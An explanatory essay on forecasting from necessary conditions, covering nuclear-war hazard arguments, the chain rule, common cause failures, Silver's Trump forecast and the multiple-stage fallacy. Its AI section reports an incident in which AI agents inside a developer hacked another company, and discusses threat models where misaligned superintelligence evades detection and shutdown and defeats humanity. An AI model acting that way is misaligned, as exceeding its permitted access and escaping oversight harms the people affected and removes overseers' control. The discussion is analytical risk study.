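The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. China tested its first bomb in 1964. By the end of 1970, no nuclear weapon had gone off in war or by accident. Strictly speaking, Snow's prediction was never tested, because it assumed there would be no agreement. But underground testing and the arms race both continued, so it is hard to believe that an explosion would have been certain without this agreement.

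Martin Hellman, an American engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, made the case from repetition more explicitly in the 1980s. In *Nuclear War*, he compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. A player with a six-chambered revolver has a one in six chance of dying each time he pulls the trigger. With 600 chambers, he can expect to live a hundred times as long. But if he plays every day, he has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and will eventually be killed.

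Hellman compares every small war, computer error and false alert to pulling the trigger. He reports 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980, one of which lasted six minutes before anyone found the error. Each of these events has a small chance of starting a nuclear war, but he argues that over a century they make one "virtually inevitable".

The roulette comparison assumes that the number of chambers never changes. Hellman argues that halving the world's arsenals would not alter the inevitability of war, and he would be right over endless time if the hazard then stayed constant at a lower level. But cutting the annual hazard from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the probability of war over a century from 63% to 39%. Hellman also thinks people can escape the roulette by giving up what he calls the mentality of war, so even in his view the inevitability depends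 on how people behave.

Hellman also describes a gambler who doubles his bet after every loss. With unlimited money, he is sure to come out a dollar ahead eventually. With limited money, he has a small chance of losing everything, which exactly offsets the likely win of a dollar. The roulette argument is similarly limited, because it holds only if there are enough trigger pulls before the game ends for some other reason.

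### How large is the hazard?

War is "virtually inevitable" within a century only if the annual hazard is fairly high. A 99% probability requires about 4.5% a year. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, later estimated the hazard at around 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. This gives a 63% probability of war over a century, with a range from about 28% to 95%. Over the 85-year life of a child born today, it gives about 57%, with a range from 25% to 92%. These figures are alarming, but his central estimate doesn't support his earlier claim that war is virtually inevitable within a century.

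Hellman now refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without naming a period. He does not think the danger has been constant. He estimates that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955, when he dates the start of nuclear deterrence. He still treats the future hazard as constant because nobody knows when the next such month will come. That is a reasonable way to average the risk over the coming decades, but not knowing when the hazard will peak is no reason to think its average will stay the same for a thousand years.

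The absence of nuclear war since 1955 is evidence against a high annual hazard. If the hazard had been 10% a year, the chance of getting through 66 years without a war would have been only about 0.1%. At 3% a year the chance would have been about 13%, and at 1% about 52%. This record therefore makes 10% hard to believe, but it is only weak evidence for a hazard of zero over one of 1%. A forecaster who began with a 0.2 probability that the hazard was zero and a 0.8 probability that it was 1% should raise the probability of zero only to about 0.33 after 66 years without war.

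A clean safety record can mislead when it is short. Hellman gives the example of the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crashes until July 2000. One crash then gave it the worst record of any airliner, because it had made so few flights. Earlier tire failures had been a warning. They had happened at least ten times as often as on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of them had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal accident, a tire burst, a tank ruptured and the fuel caught fire.

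Hellman applies the same reasoning to nuclear near misses. He compares each peaceful year to a coin that landed on tails, and says that in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge. During the missile crisis, American ships forced a Soviet submarine to surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member, the captain ordered his men to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him down. Hellman considers around 25% a reasonable estimate of the probability that the crew would have used it.

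President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to war between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at up to one in a hundred. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks one could argue for either estimate.

This disagreement affects Hellman's lower limit for the hazard. He rejects 0.1% a year as too low because he expects about fifteen crises like 1962 in the next thousand years, and thinks at least one would probably lead to nuclear war. The probability that at least one does is over 99% if each crisis has a one in three chance of leading to war, but only about 14% if each has a one in a hundred chance. His argument is therefore convincing only to someone who thinks Kennedy's estimate was closer to the truth than Bundy's.

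Experts are just as divided about the future. Scouras describes a 2005 survey in which 79 respondents estimated the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. The ten years passed without an attack, which refutes the answers of 100% but is only weak evidence for 10% over 50%.

### Falling hazards and the case for near certainty

Whether nuclear war is inevitable in the long run depends less on today's hazard than on how the hazard changes. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) calculated the eventual probability of war from a starting probability and a yearly reduction. If the hazard falls by a constant proportion each year, the eventual probability stays below one, whatever the starting value. If the hazard does not fall, or if the proportion by which it falls itself shrinks at a constant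 rate, the eventual probability is one. The third and fourth rows of the table above are examples of the two kinds of falling hazard.

When the starting hazard h and the yearly reduction r are both small, the eventual probability is approximately 1 − e^(−h/r). A starting hazard of 1% gives an eventual probability of about 63% if the hazard falls by 1% a year, and about 18% if it falls by 5% a year. Avenhaus and colleagues stress how much the reduction matters, and any chance of escaping nuclear war for good depends on it.

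Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, says that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is "all but inevitable, given long enough". He cites Avenhaus and colleagues in support, but their result for a constant reduction in the probability is a counterexample to his claim. Elsewhere he adds the missing condition, writing that nuclear war is on the way "barring major change". Scouras more carefully says that a low yearly likelihood leads to near certainty if it is "nondecreasing".

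With that condition, the claim is correct, and Rendall defends it well. He argues that the mathematics is the same even though people cause wars and can partly control the danger. If a city has ten murders a year, we can be confident that someone will be murdered there in the next decade, unless something changes drastically. He also answers people who credit the long peace to skill by comparing it to air travel. A plane lands safely mainly because of the pilot's skill and good design, but partly because of luck, and no airline can expect to be lucky forever.

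The defender of inevitability can add that reducing the hazard enough would be difficult. To keep the eventual probability at 39%, an annual hazard of 1% has to halve about every 34 years without ever leveling off. It would be about 0.13% after a century and about one in 100 million after nearly 700 years, which Hellman says is comparable to the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Governments would have to sustain this decline through every change of regime and technology. They may not know which policies help, since Scouras points out that smaller arsenals could make war less destructive and therefore more likely.

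However, a fall in the hazard can matter in practice even if it doesn't continue forever. If the hazard leveled off at one in 100 million a year, war would still have probability one over endless time, but it would probably not come for tens of millions of years. Rendall accepts that states might solve the problem first, or that something else might destroy us first. He also thinks a sufficiently powerful international government could enforce nuclear disarmament. So the argument from repetition is a strong reason not to rely on today's form of deterrence indefinitely, but it doesn't establish that nuclear war will happen.

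### Yampolskiy's near-certain catastrophe

Roman Yampolskiy's forecast for AI is much closer to certainty than Hellman's for nuclear war. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host says Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will eventually destroy human civilization at 99.99% or more. Asked about the next hundred years, Yampolskiy gives no number but compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. In another interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asks whether 99.99% within a century is right, and he replies, "Keep adding nines." In a more recent debate, reposted as *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*, the figure is 99.9% within a century, which makes survival ten times as likely as 99.99% does.

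Across the interviews, his argument has roughly these premises:

1. People will build AI with human-level general abilities, and superintelligence soon afterwards.
2. These systems will keep learning and rewriting themselves while dealing with the outside world, including people who want to misuse them.
3. No method of verification can show with 100% confidence that such a system will always be safe.
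4. A system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually make a serious mistake.
5. There is no second chance after a mistake that destroys humanity.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract premises and conclusions from podcast conversations about AI, and reconstructed much of this argument from the 2024 interview. It attributes to Yampolskiy the conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Like the theorem that no program can check every program, this conclusion does not determine the probability of catastrophe, so the third premise, on which Yampolskiy has done most of his technical work, cannot support his forecast.

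The near certainty comes from combining the fourth premise with the fifth. A billion decisions a second for a hundred years is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If each had an independent 10⁻¹⁸ chance of a mistake that destroyed humanity, the probability of catastrophe would be about 96%. With a chance of 10⁻²¹ per decision, it would be about 0.3%. The conclusion depends on which chance is closer to the truth, and nobody can measure chances this small. The argument looks strong because even 10⁻¹⁸ seems negligible.

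The decisions are not independent either. A program that handles one kind of input correctly will handle it correctly every time, as long as neither the program nor its surroundings change. Yampolskiy would answer with his second premise, since a system that keeps rewriting itself can introduce new errors. That is a fair answer, but then the relevant trials are the changes to the system, and there may be far fewer than 3 × 10¹⁸ of those.

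The fifth premise is true by definition, but only of mistakes that cause extinction. Fridman, the podcast's host, objects that there is a big leap from unintended behavior to destroying civilization. Yampolskiy replies that today's systems do limited damage only because their abilities are limited, and that the damage will grow as their abilities do. This makes worse accidents more likely, but it doesn't show that every serious mistake by a powerful system would be fatal.

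Fridman also said in 2024 that there had been no clear illustrations of AI systems doing a lot of damage, but that objection has since weakened. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company this summer. The incident showed that a leading developer can lose control of its systems, though the victim was a company and people could recover from the failure.

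Yampolskiy and the computer scientist Yann LeCun disagree about whether people could recover from the failures of much more capable systems, which Koçak and colleagues describe as one of the main differences between them. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that safety measures can keep pace. He also expects many well-behaved AI systems to protect people from the harmful ones, much as spam filters protect them from unwanted email. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about two things that determine the hazard: how fast AI will develop and whether people could correct its failures.

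The argument would fail if the chance of catastrophe fell quickly enough from one version to the next. Suppose the first superintelligent system has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and each later version has half the chance of the one before. No version is 100% safe, but the probability of catastrophe over an endless series of versions is just under 2%. Yampolskiy accepts that verification can reach 99.9% confidence and get closer to 100% with more resources. His conclusion therefore holds only if verification improves too slowly or the danger grows faster than verification improves.

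He gives reasons to expect this. Each improvement in confidence takes exponentially more resources, he says, and attackers need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. He also doubts that a safe AI could help verify its successors, because people would first have to prove it was safe. These are serious reasons to think the hazard might rise as AI improves, but they are judgments about how engineering will develop and don't support confidence of 99.9% or more.

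The comparison with perpetual motion makes those judgments sound like a law of nature. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because such machines would violate the laws of thermodynamics, but no known law gives every AI system a minimum yearly chance of destroying humanity. And even if no control could last forever, that would not show that control must fail within the century Yampolskiy's forecast covers.

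Yampolskiy wrote in 2020 that AI that is safer but not 100% safe is not safe enough when humanity's existence is at stake. This is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% can agree with it and oppose building superintelligence for that reason.

His figure also conflicts with his concessions. He tells Digital Disruption that his argument might contain a mistake, and that people might decide to build only specialized tools instead of superintelligence. He considers the second possibility very unlikely, though he hopes self-interest will persuade the people running AI companies to choose it. For a total of 99.99%, all the ways humanity could survive must have a combined probability of at most one in 10,000. If Yampolskiy's argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 10% probability in that case, Ord, Hillerbrand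 and Sandberg's formula gives a total of at most about 99.1%.

Yampolskiy says he keeps adding nines to his estimate because he meets people who expect catastrophe for reasons independent of his. Independent dangers raise the total probability of catastrophe, but adding a nine means dividing humanity's chance of survival by ten. Suppose he starts at 99.99% and learns of an independent danger with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of survival falls from 0.01% to 0.009%, so the total rises only to 99.991%. Many of these dangers also require someone to build superintelligence, so they are not independent of his.

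Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI and his opponent in his latest debate, calls such predictions unscientific and alarmist. Other researchers who are worried about extinction give lower figures. The L.A. Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10% within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

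Yampolskiy's estimates cover a century, so estimates for a single decade look further from his than they are. A constant 10% chance of extinction per decade gives a chance of about 65% over a century. Reaching 99.9% would take about 50% per decade, and reaching 99.99% about 60%. Someone who shares Hinton's doubt about whether anyone can estimate the hazard will find it hard to justify probabilities that high. If she thinks the chance per decade is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, her probability of extinction within a century is only about 55%.

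## How should a forecast be calculated from necessary conditions?

The separate probabilities of the metro line's four conditions leave a range of 0.30 to 0.70 for the probability that all four hold. A forecaster can get from there to a single figure for the opening in five steps:

1. Check that the outcome really cannot occur without each condition on the list.
2. Put the conditions in order, usually the order in which they would come about.
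3. Estimate the probability of each condition on the supposition that all the earlier ones hold.
4. Multiply these estimates together, then multiply by the probability of the outcome given that every condition holds.
5. If the outcome could occur without one of the conditions after all, add the probability that it occurs in that way.

### The chain rule

The multiplication relies on the chain rule, which states that a joint probability is the product of each condition's probability given all the earlier ones:

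P(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ given C₁) × … × P(Cₙ given C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)

The first two factors multiply to the joint probability of C₁ and C₂, by the definition of conditional probability. Multiplying that by the probability of C₃ given both adds the third condition, and so on down the list. The rule holds whether or not the conditions are independent, but if they are, the forecaster can multiply their unconditional probabilities.

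Suppose the probability of the metro's funding is 0.9. The probability of the permit is 0.85 given the funding, that of the tunnel is 0.8 given both, and that of the trains is 0.95 given all three. If all four conditions hold, the probability that the line opens on time is 0.9.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far | Probability of failing here |
|---|---|---|---|
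| Funding | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Permit | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.135 |
| Tunnel | 0.80 | 0.612 | 0.153 |
| Trains | 0.95 | 0.581 | 0.031 |
| Opening on time | 0.90 | 0.523 | 0.058 |

The line therefore has about a 0.52 probability of opening by 2035. Multiplying the four unconditional probabilities (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9) together, and then by the same 0.9 for the opening, gives only about 0.41.

The lower answer is wrong because it counts some failures twice. The unconditional figure for the tunnel, 0.7, is an average over all futures, including those in which the city never finds the money. The forecaster has already excluded those futures before she reaches the tunnel. If she then uses 0.7, she counts the lack of money once as a failure of funding and again as a reason the tunnel might not be ready.

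The conditional and unconditional probabilities also have to be consistent, and checking this can expose a bad estimate. The city has a 0.765 probability of having both money and permit, and a 0.8 probability of finishing the tunnel if it has both. Those cases account for 0.612 of the tunnel's overall probability of 0.7. The remaining 0.088 has to come from the cases in which the city lacks money or a permit, which have a probability of 0.235. The city would have to finish the tunnel in about 37% of them, which seems far too often. A forecaster who thought 10% more realistic could lower the tunnel's overall probability to about 0.64. Or she could keep the 0.7 and raise the conditional probability to about 0.88, which would bring the probability of opening on time to about 0.58.

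The conditions can go in any order, because consistent estimates always give the same product. If the forecaster starts with the permit at 0.8, the probability of funding given the permit must be about 0.96, and the product is again 0.765. Chronological order is usually easiest, since each estimate then describes a situation that someone could be in. It also makes the forecast easy to update. Once the city has its money and permit, only the last three factors remain, and the probability of opening on time rises to 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

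Treating the conditions as independent gives too low a figure in the metro example, where each success makes the next more likely, and too high a figure when conditions compete. The town with money for two of its three projects has a 2/3 probability of building the bridge and, if it does, a 1/2 probability of building the school. If it builds both, it can't build the clinic, so the whole plan has a probability of zero. Multiplying the three projects' separate probabilities of 2/3 would have given about 0.30.

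### Conditions that people can get around

The chain rule gives the probability that the line opens with all four conditions in place. If the line could also open without one of them, this figure understates its chance of opening. The online essay *Technology Forecasting* says that one of the most common errors in predicting what technology will do is to assume that a step is necessary when it isn't. A critic finds a step that looks very hard and concludes that the whole project will fail, although engineers may be able to skip or replace it. In the essay's example, someone who told the Wright brothers that their methods would never reproduce the flight of birds would have been right, but wrong to infer that people would never fly.

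For each condition, the forecaster should therefore try to describe a way for the outcome to occur without it. If she succeeds, she can reword the condition more generally, such as by replacing "a finished tunnel" with "a finished route". Or she can keep the condition and add the probability of the alternative at the end. The city had a 0.05 probability of giving up on the tunnel and opening the line on surface tracks. Adding this to 0.52 gives about 0.57. The two probabilities can be added because the 0.52 covers only futures in which the line opens with a tunnel. If she rewords the condition, she should not also add the probability of the surface route, because "a finished route" already includes it.

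When two routes can both work, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice. Suppose the metro's money could come from the national government, with a probability of 0.7, or from a bond sale, with a probability of 0.6. These add up to 1.3, which cannot be a probability. If the probability of getting money from both is 0.4, the probability of getting it from at least one is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.9.

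*Technology Forecasting* argues that a technology fails only if every route to it fails. The essay cites the Manhattan Project, which simultaneously pursued several methods of producing uranium and plutonium for the first atomic bombs. This is a good argument for funding parallel projects, but a long list of routes can make success look more likely than it is if the routes share a requirement. All of the Manhattan Project's methods would have been useless if an explosive chain reaction had not worked.

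Suppose a technology has five possible routes that all depend on one principle. The principle has a 0.5 probability of being correct, and if it is, each route independently has a 0.3 probability of working. The probability that at least one route works is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 0.42. A forecaster who treated the routes as wholly independent, each with an overall probability of 0.15, would get about 0.56.

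Some conditions are truly necessary. According to *Technology Forecasting*, the best evidence against a technology is a law of physics that would rule out every version of it. The essay applies this to cryonics, which is preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Showing that the brain loses the relevant information within minutes or hours of death would refute cryonics. But it would be a mistake to assign a 10% chance each to dying in a hospital, being preserved within a few hours, the cryonics company surviving and doctors regrowing a healthy body, and multiply them. A person can die elsewhere, another organization might take over if the company goes bankrupt, and revival might not require regrowing the old body.

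A step can also be necessary in practice because nobody has an alternative. The essay compares two ways of producing human genomes designed for particular traits. Selecting embryos over many generations in a laboratory requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective way to do that. Engineers can assemble a genome from scratch in many ways. The author therefore bet on the second approach, although the first had a large head start. Listing necessary conditions would be a reasonable way to forecast embryo selection, but it would probably underestimate the chance that genome synthesis succeeds.

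### Shared causes

Ignoring dependence between the conditions makes the metro forecaster's probability wrong by about 0.1, but in engineering it can make an estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Suppose a power plant has two cooling pumps and needs at least one of them. Each has a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a blocked water intake or a mistake that the same mechanic made on each. The probability of a shared failure is then 1 in 10,000. Separate failures that happen at the same time add less than 1 in a million. The probability that both pumps fail is therefore about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times what it would be if the failures were independent.

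The chain rule gives the same answer. The first pump fails with a probability of 0.001. If it has failed, the probability that a shared cause has made the second fail too is about 0.1. The probability that both fail is therefore about 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. An engineer who assumes independence uses 0.001 for the second pump as well, even though the second pump is more likely to have failed if the first has.

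Extra pumps hardly reduce the risk of total failure if the shared causes affect every pump. With ten pumps, the probability that all fail is still about 1 in 10,000, whereas assuming independence would give 10⁻³⁰.

Engineers call these common cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that they can defeat the purpose of having spare components, and date the first guideline on modeling them to a 1975 American reactor safety study. The beta factor is the share of failures that strike all the components. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests a "presumably conservative" beta factor of 0.1 for a first pass, the same share as in the pump example. Analysts then examine more closely the components that most affect the result. A comparison of six Swedish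 safety assessments found that pumps and motor-operated valves contributed most to common cause failures.

The beta factor accounts for causes that nobody has identified. The IAEA advises analysts to model specific causes directly wherever they can. At the Surry nuclear plant in the United States, analysts found that steam could disable all three pump lines of a backup water system, although two of the pumps ran on electric motors and the third on a turbine. They added this mechanism to their model as a separate event. An analyst who does this has to exclude those failures from the beta factor so that they aren't counted twice. *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003) studies such causes by reviewing common cause failures of pumps at American commercial nuclear plants from 1980 to 2000.

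A forecaster can treat a shared cause in the same way, by calculating the joint probability for each case and then averaging. Suppose the metro needs money from two investors. Each will pay with a probability of 0.9 in normal times but only 0.3 in a recession, and the probability of a recession is 0.25. The probability that both pay is then 0.81 in normal times and 0.09 in a recession. Weighting these by 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.63. Multiplying the two investors' overall probabilities of paying, which are 0.75 each, would give only about 0.56.

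The same recession also makes it more likely that neither investor pays. The probability is 0.13, compared with about 0.06 if the investors were independent. Shared causes therefore make success less likely for a plant that needs only one pump to work, but more likely for a project that needs every investor to pay.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump won in 2016. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/64, or about 2%.

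His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because things with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver made this point in a review of his mistakes, but still concluded that his early forecasts had been overconfident. A single event is some evidence, so someone who had thought 2% and 12% equally likely to be right should favor 12% by six to one after the win.

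Silver also admitted that he had not based the early forecasts on a statistical model. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) explains that they were subjective odds written as percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. The nomination process dated only from 1972, so Silver had little data for a proper model.

In his review, Silver suggested he should have started at 10 to 12%. A standard rule for small samples gives about this figure for a type of candidate that has failed in all six to eight earlier attempts. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubted that the new number meant much. It was high enough to reduce the embarrassment but low enough to stay credible, and he thought Silver would probably not have published it if Trump had lost. Wang had relied on the polls, which had long pointed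 to Trump.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, observed that every candidate had to get through much the same stages. If each of the seventeen original candidates had a 1 in 64 chance, their chances would add up to only about 0.27, although the party was almost certain to nominate one of them. Trump was leading the polls at the time, which counts against a reply Silver could have made, that the stages were harder for Trump than for the others. Running the same calculation for every rival is an easy check on this kind of forecast. If seventeen equally strong candidates faced six equally hard stages, each candidate would need about a 0.62 chance of passing each stage for their chances of nomination to add up to one.

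Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam thought the main problem was dependence between the stages. Whatever helps a candidate win one stage also helps in the others, and winning brings momentum. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* adds that the choice of six stages was arbitrary, and that by the endgame party leaders had far less than a 50% chance of stopping Trump.

The effect could be large, as a simple model shows. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a candidate is much stronger than the experts believe. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.4, so before the race the probability of passing any given stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as in Silver's list. But the probability of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 0.11, which is about seven times 1/64. A candidate who has passed four stages is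 probably strong, and passes the last two with probability of about 0.72.

These numbers are invented, but 0.72 is close to the real market estimate. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and Arbital reports that prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25%. The comparison is not quite fair to Silver, because traders knew more than that Trump had passed four stages, including how weak his remaining rivals were. Still, it suggests that 50% was much too low for each of the last two stages.

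Correcting only those two stages would not have made Trump the favorite, since four factors of 1/2 multiplied by 0.75 give about 5%. Arbital accepts that a low estimate in August 2015 may have been reasonable, but criticizes the probabilities Silver gave Trump of passing the late stages if he reached them.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Yudkowsky objected that people can do this to almost anything, including things that go on to happen. He divided the problem into three parts:

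- People multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule don't revise their beliefs far enough when they merely imagine the early stages succeeding, compared with how far they would revise them if they saw it happen.
- People overlook alternative routes, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary.
- People prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a longer list gives a lower answer. Someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

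The preference for middling probabilities greatly lowers a forecast calculated from a long list of conditions. If an outcome has a probability of 0.9 and a forecaster divides it into twenty equally likely stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 0.995. If the forecaster gives each stage 0.95 instead, the forecast falls to about 0.36. Arbital suggests that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk of setting these probabilities too low, because they have learned to distrust figures such as 90%. Yet the prediction markets' 75% chance of Trump's nomination implied roughly an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention.

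Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages gives the right answer if every estimate is right, however many stages there are, because the chain rule is a theorem. For example, splitting a stage with a probability of 0.81 into two with conditional probabilities of 0.9 leaves the product unchanged. Yudkowsky therefore went too far when he called the method "a doomed methodology" and concluded that nobody should use it. His three complaints are all about bad inputs: estimates that aren't properly conditional, conditions that aren't necessary, and probabilities that are too close to 0.5. A forecaster who replaces the list with one overall guess avoids these errors, but she also loses the chance to find out which condition she is worried about.

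Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work by multiplying the chances of getting through each step. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each estimate assuming nothing earlier had gone wrong. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to do it would probably have very cheap computers. He knew of no likely alternative to simulation, since he gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

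Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would imply. He called this a real drawback and a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. He also admitted that an earlier version of his list had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. But he thought working through the steps helps people who would otherwise have little to go on and counteracts the tendency to plan too optimistically.

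Kaufman then asked whether the error is common in practice. Two examples cannot show whether a method usually helps or harms, so he pointed to companies that routinely use it to estimate how many website visitors will become customers. They multiply together the shares of visitors who continue from each step to the next. According to Kaufman, these estimates are fairly accurate, and much more so than guesses of the overall share.

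This is good evidence that the method can work, but websites are an unusually favorable case. A company can measure how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. Those people had all passed the earlier steps, so the company gets a conditional estimate without having to imagine that those steps had succeeded. Too few candidates like Trump had won four stages for anyone to measure how they fare afterward. Kaufman ended by asking for more examples of success or failure, and without a larger collection nobody can say how often forecasters of single events get their conditional estimates badly wrong.

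A dispute about AI shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether someone has conditioned properly. A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, put the chance of such a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals, at 2.6%. He multiplied five figures:

- 0.9 that people build superintelligent AI;
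- 0.3 that ordinary training fails to align it;
- 0.3 that better methods fail as well;
- 0.4 that people don't catch it misbehaving and shut it down in time;
- 0.8 that it is able to defeat humanity.

The reviewer knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that each probability he gave assumed the earlier conditions had been met. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that saying so is not enough. The reviewer had defended his probabilities partly by appealing to general uncertainty about every step, and Harms objected that someone who is imagining a series of specific situations cannot fall back on general uncertainty partway through.

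Harms has a point, because if ordinary training has already failed, the problem is probably harder than the reviewer expected, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the last three figures to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 would almost triple the total, to about 7%. But the reviewer may have already allowed for this, and we can only tell whether 0.3 or 0.5 is closer to the truth by examining the arguments for the individual steps.

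Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out, such as people gradually losing control to AI without any sudden attack, or a person using obedient AI to cause the catastrophe. The reviewer had separately given the second of these 8%, so his total for that route and the five-stage route together could be as high as 10.6%.

### The same error in reverse

Long lists can also make an outcome look too likely. Someone who wants to show that a disaster is probable can list many ways it could happen and give each a small chance. If twenty routes each have a true probability of 0.1%, the probability that at least one occurs is at most 2%. But few people are comfortable giving a figure as low as 0.1%. If the forecaster gives each route 2% and treats them as independent, the combined probability is about 33%. Often people give no numbers, and saying that there are "many ways this could go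 wrong" has the same effect.

This is the multiple-stage fallacy applied to the opposite outcome. People avoid disaster only if they get past all twenty dangers, so the list of dangers is also a list of conditions for safety. Giving each danger a 2% probability means giving safety a 98% probability at each stage, when 99.9% would be right. Harms, who is himself very pessimistic about AI, gives the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. She would conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone within the century, although she chose 99% only because it sounded reasonable for a year she knew nothing about.

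A forecaster can guard against errors in both directions by calculating the probabilities of success and failure from the same list. In the metro table, the last column gives the probability that the project first fails at each step. Those five figures add up to about 0.48, and adding the 0.52 probability of opening on time brings the total to 1. The sum counts no failure twice, because a project can have only one first failure. Adding the unconditional chances of failure instead (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, plus 0.1 for a late opening) would have put the probability of failure at 0.8.

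## How well do people and language models judge combinations of conditions?

Most people judge the probability of a chain of events without using the chain rule or any other calculation. They often rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A combination can never be more probable than any of its parts, because each part is a necessary condition of the combination.

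### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a study of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

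No forecaster contradicted herself, because each saw only one version. We also can't tell from the averages which estimate was wrong. The Polish scenario may have made a break in relations seem too likely, or the forecasters who read only about the break may have overlooked Poland and given too low a figure. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 245 students. One group put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2% on average, while another put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

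In other experiments the same person judged both versions. The best known is about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate of 31 who is outspoken and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They argued that people judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how probable it is. Even when they showed another group both the correct argument and the argument from resemblance, 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

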